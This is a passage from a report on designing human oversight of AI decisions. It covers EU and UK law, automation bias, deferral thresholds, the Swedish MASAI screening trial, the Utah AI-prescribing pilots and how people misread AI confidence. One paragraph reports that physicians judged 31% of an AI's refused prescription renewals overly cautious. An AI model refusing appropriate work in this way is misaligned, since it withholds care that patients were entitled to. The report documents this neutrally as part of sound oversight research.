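Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act is clearer than the GDPR on this point but more permissive overall. It generally lets organisations automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health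 records. A British lender can often automate a decision openly, so it has less reason than a German one to add a token reviewer.

### Who must prevent automation bias, and how anyone could prove it

The AI Act is the first EU law that Laux and Ruschemeier know of that names a cognitive bias, but they see problems with how it does so. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, staffing and what happens to people who disagree with the system. Article 26, which covers the deployer, does not mention automation bias.

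Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty just by adding a warning about automation bias to the manual, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that the competence and support that Article 26 requires should include whatever deployers can do to make overseers aware of the bias. Both readings are plausible, but no court has yet had to decide whether to adopt them.

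The other problem is proof, because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong approval doesn't show that the overseer deferred to the machine, since careful people also make mistakes. Showing bias normally takes many decisions or an experiment, which would be slow and expensive to run for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions, including the time stamps on decisions and what overseers were told about the bias.

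An overseer's decision sometimes can't be judged against an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The provider's fairness standard requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails. But inviting one more woman would have raised the figure to 100%, and an overseer might reasonably consider a gap of one person fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so a court could agree with the overseer.

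Regulators may not always need to prove bias. A regulator who finds that a hospital gave its doctors twenty seconds per report has good evidence of inadequate support under Article 26, without proving what any doctor was thinking. Proof of bias matters more when an injured patient has to show why a particular error got through.

The Act's focus on one bias could also lead a provider worried about Article 14 to design software that makes overseers doubt every output, which would increase wrong overrides. In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that technical standards refer to current research on all the relevant biases, including algorithm aversion. They chose standards because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely. Lawmakers amended the Act a year later but left this part unchanged. A European standard covering human oversight was still in development in December 2025, when AESIA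 revised its guide.

### Whether the law should rely on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Later experiments further support him, since human review often failed to improve accuracy. Green's more distinctive claim is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can promise that an official will check each result, and so adopt a crude algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

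The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as she writes in a passage that the EDPS quotes. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that she was distracted and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task of the kind that people are known to do badly.

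The AI Act offers some protection against this, because Articles 14 and 26 put the duties on organisations. A doctor who misses an error has not broken either article. However, neither article stops the hospital from disciplining the doctor, or a patient from suing.

Green wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that case. Under this proposal, the Polish job centres would have had to show that their advisers could and would override the algorithm. The proposal fits public agencies better than private employers, whose software choices don't need public approval. A trial before launch would also miss rare failures, and staff may become less careful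 once the trial ends.

There are good reasons to keep a legal duty of human oversight even where overseers add little accuracy. When a system refuses someone a loan or a benefit, they need a person who can hear their side and reverse the decision. A duty on the deployer also lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed if an organisation gives its overseers no time or power. And a person can stop a system for a reason its designers didn't foresee, such as a sudden run of odd results that no automatic check covers. These benefits depend on overseers having real authority, but none requires them to approve every routine case.

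Green's proposal is compatible with all three because it would restrict the use of the algorithm, not the role of the person. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues for human oversight with continuous assessment of whether it works. The EDPS agrees with part of Green's criticism. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its makers fix it. The AI Act's main weakness here is that Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying how to demonstrate it.

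Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks that both the law and much of the research pay too much attention to one person facing one machine. In her view, oversight depends on relations among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people it affects. A doctor who would once have asked a colleague about a doubtful scan may not bother when the software gives a confident answer. Over time, the doctor loses some of the expertise that oversight requires. Banks does not test her theory, and her evidence that AI weakens these relations is mostly indirect. The Polish case gives her view some support, because the advisers had formal power to override the algorithm but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Relations with managers were only part of the problem, however, because heavy workloads, too little training and unclear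 rules also held the advisers back.

### Evidence an auditor could ask for

An auditor can check many of these duties through records, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart is not enough to show who is competent to oversee a system. The list below draws mainly on DLA Piper's advice to companies and on the EDPS checklist, which is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and not a test of legal compliance.

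- A document that names the overseers, states what each is there to achieve, and gives them explicit power to override the system.
- Training records that cover the system's known failures and automation bias, with new training after major updates.
- The maximum workload per shift, alongside time stamps showing how long overseers actually spent on each case.
- A log of what the system proposed, what the person decided and the reason for any override.
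- The name of whoever can halt the whole system, how long a halt takes, and proof that staff can order one without being punished.
- For remote biometric identification, two separate verification records for each match that the organisation acted on.
- The number of appeals, how many succeeded, and what the organisation changed as a result.
- Reviews of past failures that look for causes in the system and the working conditions as well as in the overseer's conduct.
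- Results from tests of whether overseers notice errors, including planted ones.

The override log is easy to misread without the other records. As DLA Piper points out, a system with almost no overrides may be excellent, or its overseers may be approving everything. If the log shows three overrides in 10,000 cases and the time stamps show a median of four seconds per case, the auditor has good reason to suspect that overseers are approving everything. If overseers took several minutes over each case and few appeals succeeded, the low number is more reassuring.

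## Choosing which decisions reach a person, and when

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans has to choose where in the process to put its loan officers. The AI Act leaves this choice open for most high-risk systems, and some options need far more staff than others. If the bank gets 2,000 applications a day and an officer needs five minutes for each, checking all of them takes about 21 full-time officers, while checking one in 20 takes about one. Before comparing options, it helps to split the decision into parts, because software may do some parts well and others badly.

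### The four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that people can hand to a machine into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others.

For a loan, gathering means collecting the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. Analysis turns these into an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. Choosing means approving the loan, refusing it or offering a smaller one, and acting means paying out the money or sending the refusal. A bank could fully automate the first two stages, have the software suggest a choice that an officer confirms, and then pay out the money automatically.

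Automating an early stage of a decision limits what a person at a later stage can correct. Two banks could both have a loan officer make the final choice, but one officer reads the applicant's bank statements while the other sees only a score from software. If the software has missed the applicant's second job, the first officer might notice the extra income. The second officer has full authority to decide but sees only the incorrect score.

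Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each option first by how it affects people's mental workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency, and the loss of skills they no longer practise. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

The stages are harder to separate in some current systems. A language model that reads a loan file and recommends a decision may gather, analyse and choose in one step. There is then no natural point for an officer to step in, unless the bank has the model list the facts first and an officer checks them before the model continues.

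### Five places for a person

| Placement | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides, with AI advice | Time for every case, and information besides the advice | The person adopts the advice without weighing it |
| The AI decides and a person approves each case | Time for every case, the underlying evidence, and a pause before the decision takes effect | Approval becomes a habit, especially when nearly every case is right |
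| The AI handles easy cases and passes on the rest | A good estimate of which cases are hard, and time for those | Mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence never reach a person |
| A person checks a sample afterwards | Decisions that someone can undo, the original evidence, and enough cases to show a pattern | Most individual errors stand, and rare ones may never enter the sample |
| A person hears appeals | People who know about the decision and can afford to wait, and a reviewer who can look beyond the AI's reasons | People who don't complain get no review |

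The first two arrangements can look identical on a form signed by an officer, but they differ in how little the officer has to do. An officer who has to decide must form some view of the applicant, although seeing the AI's advice first may affect that view. If the officer only has to approve, they can click the same button 300 times a day without forming a view. People who approve the actions of AI agents may face the same problem.

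Whether a later check is good enough depends on what someone can still undo. A bank can reopen a wrong refusal after a month, though the applicant may have lost the house by then. The bank can't easily recover a loan from someone who is unable to repay. So it may make sense for an officer to approve large loans before payment but to check refusals of small ones afterwards. Delaying payment can also help, because if the money goes out 24 hours after the decision, an officer who spots a mistake the same day can stop the payment.

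Sampling is better at finding a general problem than at protecting any one applicant. If one decision in 1,000 is badly wrong and an officer checks 50 a month, the sample will include a bad decision in only about one month in 20. If a faulty update raises the rate to one in ten, each month's sample will almost certainly include at least one bad decision.

Appeals, by contrast, can correct individual decisions but give a distorted picture of the software's overall accuracy. If the software wrongly refuses 200 people, 20 appeal and 15 win, 185 wrong refusals stand. People who are short of time or don't understand the refusal are probably less likely to appeal, and hardly anyone appeals a loan the bank should have refused. A bank can combine appeals with sampling to cover some of these gaps, but neither stops a harmful decision before it takes effect.

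### Working out which cases to review

Under a deferral rule, the AI handles some cases and passes the rest to a person. The bank first estimates the chance that the AI is wrong on each case. This estimate can come from the AI's stated confidence, a second model that predicts the first one's mistakes, or how much several models disagree. The bank then sets a threshold and sends every case above it to an officer.

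The threshold should depend on what review costs and what it achieves. Suppose a wrong decision that goes through costs the bank €1,000 on average, an officer's review costs €5, and the bank loses €200 whenever an officer changes a right decision to a wrong one. Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong and, as before, *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the wrong-override rate.

Review saves money only if the AI is wrong and the officer corrects it, so the expected saving is *p* × *c* × 1,000. The bank pays the €5 in every case. It also loses €200 if the AI was right and the officer overrides it, which adds an expected (1 − *p*) × *w* × 200. Review is therefore worthwhile when

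*p* × *c* × 1,000 > 5 + (1 − *p*) × *w* × 200

With *M* for the cost of a missed error, *r* for the cost of a review and *V* for the cost of a wrong override, solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*r* + *wV*) / (*cM* + *wV*)

If officers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions, the threshold for review is 9/604, or about 1.5%. An application with a 1% chance of error should go through without review, and one with a 3% chance should go to an officer. If review were free and both kinds of mistake cost the same, this rule would be the same as the break-even rule for accuracy.

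If the officers are overloaded and their catch rate drops to 20%, the threshold rises to 9/204, or about 4.4%. A case with a 3% chance of error now costs more to review than the review saves, so the bank should send the officers fewer cases. It could also hire more officers. Because a lighter load may itself restore the officers' catch rate, the bank has to recalculate the threshold as that rate changes.

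In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 applications, the AI has a 0.5% chance of error on each of 8,000, a 3% chance on each of 1,500 and a 20% chance on each of 500, so it makes about 185 mistakes. The costs are the same as before.

| Arrangement | Errors that go through | Right decisions spoiled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 185 | 0 | €185,000 |
| Officers review the 2,000 riskier cases and catch 60% of errors | 98 | 37 | €115,400 |
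| Officers review everything and catch 60% | 74 | 196 | €163,300 |
| Officers review everything, are overloaded and catch 20% | 148 | 196 | €237,300 |

Reviewing every case lets the fewest errors through if the officers stay alert, but it costs the bank more than reviewing a fifth of them. If the extra work overloads the officers, the bank would do better with no review at all.

Routing should depend on the stakes as much as on the chance of error. If a mistake on a business loan costs €10,000 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold for that loan falls to 0.15%. A bank that looks only at the AI's confidence would let many such loans through without review, and would spend its officers' time on small, uncertain loans where a mistake matters little.

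To use the formula, an organization must assign a number to how bad each kind of mistake is. This is easier for a bank than for a hospital weighing a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. The formula also leaves out any right a person may have to be heard by a human.

### Learned deferral and its failures

A simple threshold sends people the cases that are hard for the AI, but these may be just as hard for people. Suppose an AI correctly reads 70% of blurred scans and 85% of scans that show an implant, while a radiologist correctly reads 60% and 95%. A threshold based only on the AI's chance of error would send the radiologist the blurred scans first, even though the radiologist reads them less accurately than the AI.

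Learned deferral is meant to avoid this. Developers train a routing rule on past cases for which they have the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. For a new case, the rule estimates how likely the AI and the person each are to be right, and defers to the person if the person has the better chance. In this example, it would send the scans with implants to the radiologist and leave the blurred scans to the AI.

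Collecting that data takes a lot of work, because people have to judge many cases that the AI could have handled. The data also reflects particular people in particular conditions. A radiologist who did well on a mixed list of scans may do worse on a list of only difficult ones, and a new colleague may have different strengths. Developers would therefore have to keep measuring people's performance as well as the AI's.

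Every kind of deferral depends on its estimates, and miscalibrated scores can make it fail without anyone noticing. In the bank's batch, 8,000 applications each had an estimated 0.5% chance of error. If the real figure is 3%, officers should review all of these applications, but the rule still sends them none. About 240 errors go through instead of 40, and the officers see nothing unusual in the cases they do review.

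A change in the cases can have the same effect even if the scores were once accurate. A bank might train its system on people with steady salaries and then advertise to freelancers, whose income varies from month to month. The system could give them confident scores even though nobody has tested its accuracy on freelancers. The bank can sometimes notice the change before loans go bad by comparing new applicants with past ones.

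Some confident errors would get through even if every score were perfectly calibrated. A 0.5% chance of error in each of 8,000 cases still means about 40 mistakes, and none of them reach a person, because deferral passes on only low-confidence cases. If one of them involves a dangerous condition the software has never encountered, the main problem is that nobody is warned.

The obvious remedy is to send officers a random sample of the confident cases, mixed in with the others so that the officers can't tell which are which. A sample of 400 would contain about two errors if the 0.5% estimate is right and about 12 if the real rate is 3%. At €5 a review, it would cost €2,000. The sample probably wouldn't catch a one-off disaster, but it would reveal badly wrong scores fairly cheaply, provided the officers look carefully enough to notice the errors.

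### Routing mammograms in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested routing on a large scale in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. Software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations at low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those at high risk went to two. About 90% went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

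This is a cautious form of deferral. The score determined how much human attention an examination received, but even the lowest-scoring examinations went to one radiologist. That radiologist still had a chance to see a tumour that the software confidently missed.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*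 summarises.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group also needed 44.2% less screen reading. This is close to the 45% the routing should save if 90% of examinations get one reading and 10% get two, since the average would fall from 2 readings to 1.1.

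The full trial found a statistically clear increase in cancers detected at screening, with a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 against 5.1, a difference that *Augmentation or erosion?* notes was not statistically significant.

The trial hasn't shown that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, but the confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 includes anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The new method did pass the test the researchers had set in advance, which was that its rate be at most 20% higher.

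It is also unclear how much detecting the extra cancers helped the women who had them. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers probably wouldn't have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped, or some may never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity doesn't settle this, because finding more harmless cancers would raise it too. Some evidence does suggest a benefit. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that hadn't spread beyond where they started, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

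MASAI also combined two changes, giving radiologists fewer examinations to read and the software's marks to help them. The trial compared the combination with ordinary double reading, so it can't show how much of the extra detection came from the routing. Single reading alone would presumably find fewer cancers than double reading, which suggests that the marks account for much of the gain.

Other trials put the AI elsewhere in the same task, and a hospital can't take a result for one placement as evidence for another. In the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, cancer detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 when that radiologist had AI advice. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and so did AI alone (0.98). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening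 Mammography* calculates an average for MASAI and these two studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

Under a bolder design, no radiologist would read the lowest-scoring mammograms. In 2020 Dembrower and colleagues tested this on past examinations from 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 without it. According to *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, they concluded that the software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. They also proposed sending women with very high scores for further tests, such as MRI, even after two radiologists had seen nothing wrong. Both changes would make better use of human effort. But a study of old scans can't show how radiologists would behave once the easy cases were gone. Nor does MASAI show that removing the last human reader is safe, because every woman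 in it had at least one.

### Loosening oversight in stages in Utah

A regulator can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this in a one-year pilot of Nolla Health's app, which began prescribing acne treatments to adults in October 2026. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses among treatments that physicians have approved in advance.

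ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes Nolla's three-stage plan. In the first stage, for the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a person.

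The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* largely matches this description. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different terms, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The differences could determine whether a patient uses a wrong prescription for a day or a week.

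The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The system advances only if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, it has no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. After a severe event, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

Throughout, the AI can't prescribe oral drugs, and it has to block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These fixed exclusions don't use any estimate of error, so they still work if the AI is confidently wrong about a treatment, but they depend on the AI recognising severe acne and on patients answering truthfully. The state says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A mild cream for acne is a sensible place to start by that standard.

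The first 100 patients provide little evidence about rare harm. By the same rule of thumb as for clean audits, 100 cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 rule out only rates above about 0.6%. A treatment that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100.

These figures also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 60%, 100 cases with no reported errors rule out only error rates above about 5%. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026) that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. The live stage is still valuable because it shows what happens when patients take their own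 photos and use the treatment.

Under the 95% standard, a system with five disagreements in its first 100 cases would pass, although its true disagreement rate could be as high as about 11%. If the rate stayed at 5% in the second stage, about 25 of 500 patients would receive prescriptions that a physician wouldn't have approved. Many of those might be harmless differences of opinion, since two dermatologists may also choose different creams.

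In an earlier Utah pilot, the agreement rate depended on how people counted agreement. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and in the first phase a physician had to authorise each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, which came from the company's own physicians. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system would have passed a 95% test only by the second count.

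The same review found errors in the other direction. When the AI declined to renew a prescription and referred the case to a physician, the physicians called the referral overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would save physicians' time, but some cases that now reach a physician no longer would. The company should therefore check a good number of the newly approved cases before it stops reviewing every one.

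About three months into that pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the arrangement only after launch. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group.

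Every prescription in the acne pilot goes out under a supervising physician's licence, including those in the third stage that no physician has looked at. This gives patients someone to hold responsible, but the physician could become another moral crumple zone. Utah reduces that risk somewhat by barring the company from using its user terms to disclaim liability for medical harm, and by requiring it to insure against such harm or cover the cost itself.

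Utah has also changed how Doctronic qualifies for lighter review. At first, the whole system could advance after patients had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another. The same reasoning should apply to groups of patients. Nolla's adviser hopes to extend the acne service to people aged 13 and over, but a clean record in adults would be weak evidence of how well the AI treats teenagers.

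## Presenting outputs so that people read them correctly

Once a case reaches a doctor or a loan officer, they have to work out what the AI's output means. The output may be a flag, a confidence figure, an explanation or a list of sources, and people misread all of them.

### Scores and flags

Suppose a clinic uses software to screen people for a disease that 1% of them have. The software flags 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). A flagged patient has about an 8% chance of having the disease, but someone reading the flag could easily think the chance is 90%.

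Bayes' rule gives this figure by combining the software's performance with the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the people screened:

chance of disease after a flag = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%

The same result is easier to see in counts of people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Doesn't have it | 99 | 891 | 990 |
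| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged people are ill, so a doctor who treats everyone with a flag will mostly treat healthy people. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 times as many healthy people as ill ones. The flag is still informative, since it raises a person's chance of disease from 1% to about 8%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%.

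Real products have the same problem. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes software with regulatory clearance that detects lung clots in scans with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, the software classifies about 95% of scans correctly, yet 63% of its flags are false alarms. When the target is rarer, a much larger share of flags are false. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* tested three tools meant to detect AI-generated images of a common laboratory test. If one image in 200 were fake, only about 1% of the best tool's alarms would be right, so a journal editor who acted on all of them would accuse many honest researchers.

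The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common the condition is where the tool is used. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives an example from Germany's public health institute. When a rapid COVID test has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 2% of its positive results are correct if 5 people in 10,000 are infected, and about 82% are correct if 1,000 in 10,000 are. A software company therefore can't publish one figure for how often a flag is correct and expect it to hold in every hospital.

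The usual mistake is to read "most sick people get flagged" as "most flagged people are sick". Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind, with all figures in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with certainty. The average score was negative, meaning confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones, and a doctor who is sure of a wrong figure has little reason to check it.

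An AI can also learn a wrong base rate from its training data. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46 people decided, with AI advice, whether fictional patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. When the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, participants were worse at judging when to follow it. The AI's bias and the participants' neglect of base rates also reinforced each other.

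### Whether counts help

People solve Bayesian problems more often when the figures are counts rather than percentages, but most still get the answer wrong. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which found that about 4% of people solve these problems with percentages and about 24% with counts. Doctors may gain more, according to a study described in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*. When 24 experienced physicians were given percentages, their estimates of the chance of colon cancer after a positive test ranged from 1% to 99%. The right answer was about 5%, and 16 of another 24 physicians found it when given counts.

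One reason people still fail when given counts is that they convert them back into probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants did this and then got lost in the calculation. Training can help more than a change of format. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant from percentages, and 87% could after learning to turn percentages into counts.

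Counts work less well when one result follows another, for example when a flagged patient then has a blood test. In a trial reported in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025), 36.2% of 329 students answered correctly when counts were used for one positive test, but only 4.9% did for two in a row. With odds, 21.6% were right for one test and 10.6% for two.

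With odds, the second step is simple multiplication. In the clinic's case, the odds of disease before any result are 10 to 990. A flag is nine times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 90 to 990. A second positive result from an equally good test makes them 810 to 990, a probability of about 45%. Multiplying again works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, so running the same software twice would add almost nothing.

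In all these experiments, people had to do the calculation themselves, but a screen can show them the result, such as "Of 108 people flagged, 9 had the disease." Schulz and colleagues object that no single figure is valid for every patient, because a doctor has to adjust the base rate to each one. A 70-year-old smoker and a healthy 30-year-old with the same flag have different chances of having lung cancer. Even so, a figure from the hospital's own patients would be a much better starting point than the software's sensitivity.

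### What a language model's text leaves out

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its internal confidence. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 46% on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 46%. Users normally see only the answer and supporting text, which may read as if the answer were certain.

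In the main experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

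The study used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of wording matched to confidence |
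|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the ordinary explanations did little better than chance. Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions participants saw, compared with 85% in the larger pool. Someone used to the model's normal performance would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. But the choice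 of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. The researchers had the models write long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Discrimination, or how well readers told correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, with no sign of a real difference.

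The last column of the table shows the results when the opening words ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's confidence. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match, and they chose the cut-offs that gave the best results, so the column somewhat overstates how well the method works. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than with ordinary explanations.

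Reading the model's outputs more accurately did not lead people to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants' own answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. A specialist, or anyone with time to look things up, might gain more from the same warning.

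### Putting uncertainty into words and numbers

A confidence label only works if people agree on what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted percentages in different ways. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. Several switched between interpretations during one interview. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that", which could lead people to skip checks they should make themselves.

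The same researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the medical answers, for example, gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Some participants also saw a high- or low-confidence indicator, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. Whether the answer was right made a difference of the same size. A warning that lowers ratings by 0.15 points probably won't stop many people from acting on a wrong dose, though the study measured impressions, not actions.

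Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer mattered. Confident errors damaged trust the most, so Warren and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards stating low confidence. However, needless warnings can lead to under-reliance.

A translated phrase may not affect readers the same way as the original. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o used phrases of certainty or doubt, 59% of those in Japanese expressed doubt, such as "perhaps", whereas 80% of those in Mandarin expressed certainty. How much people relied on the same kind of phrase also varied by language. A company that tests its wording in English would have to test it again in other languages.

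Perfect calibration might not be the best goal when people are meant to learn from the AI. In an experiment with 300 people, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared an AI that gave overly cautious probabilities with a corrected version. As the title indicates, the miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration, perhaps because its caution offset their overconfidence. An overseer who must act on the probabilities would still need accurate ones.

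### Whether current models know when they are right

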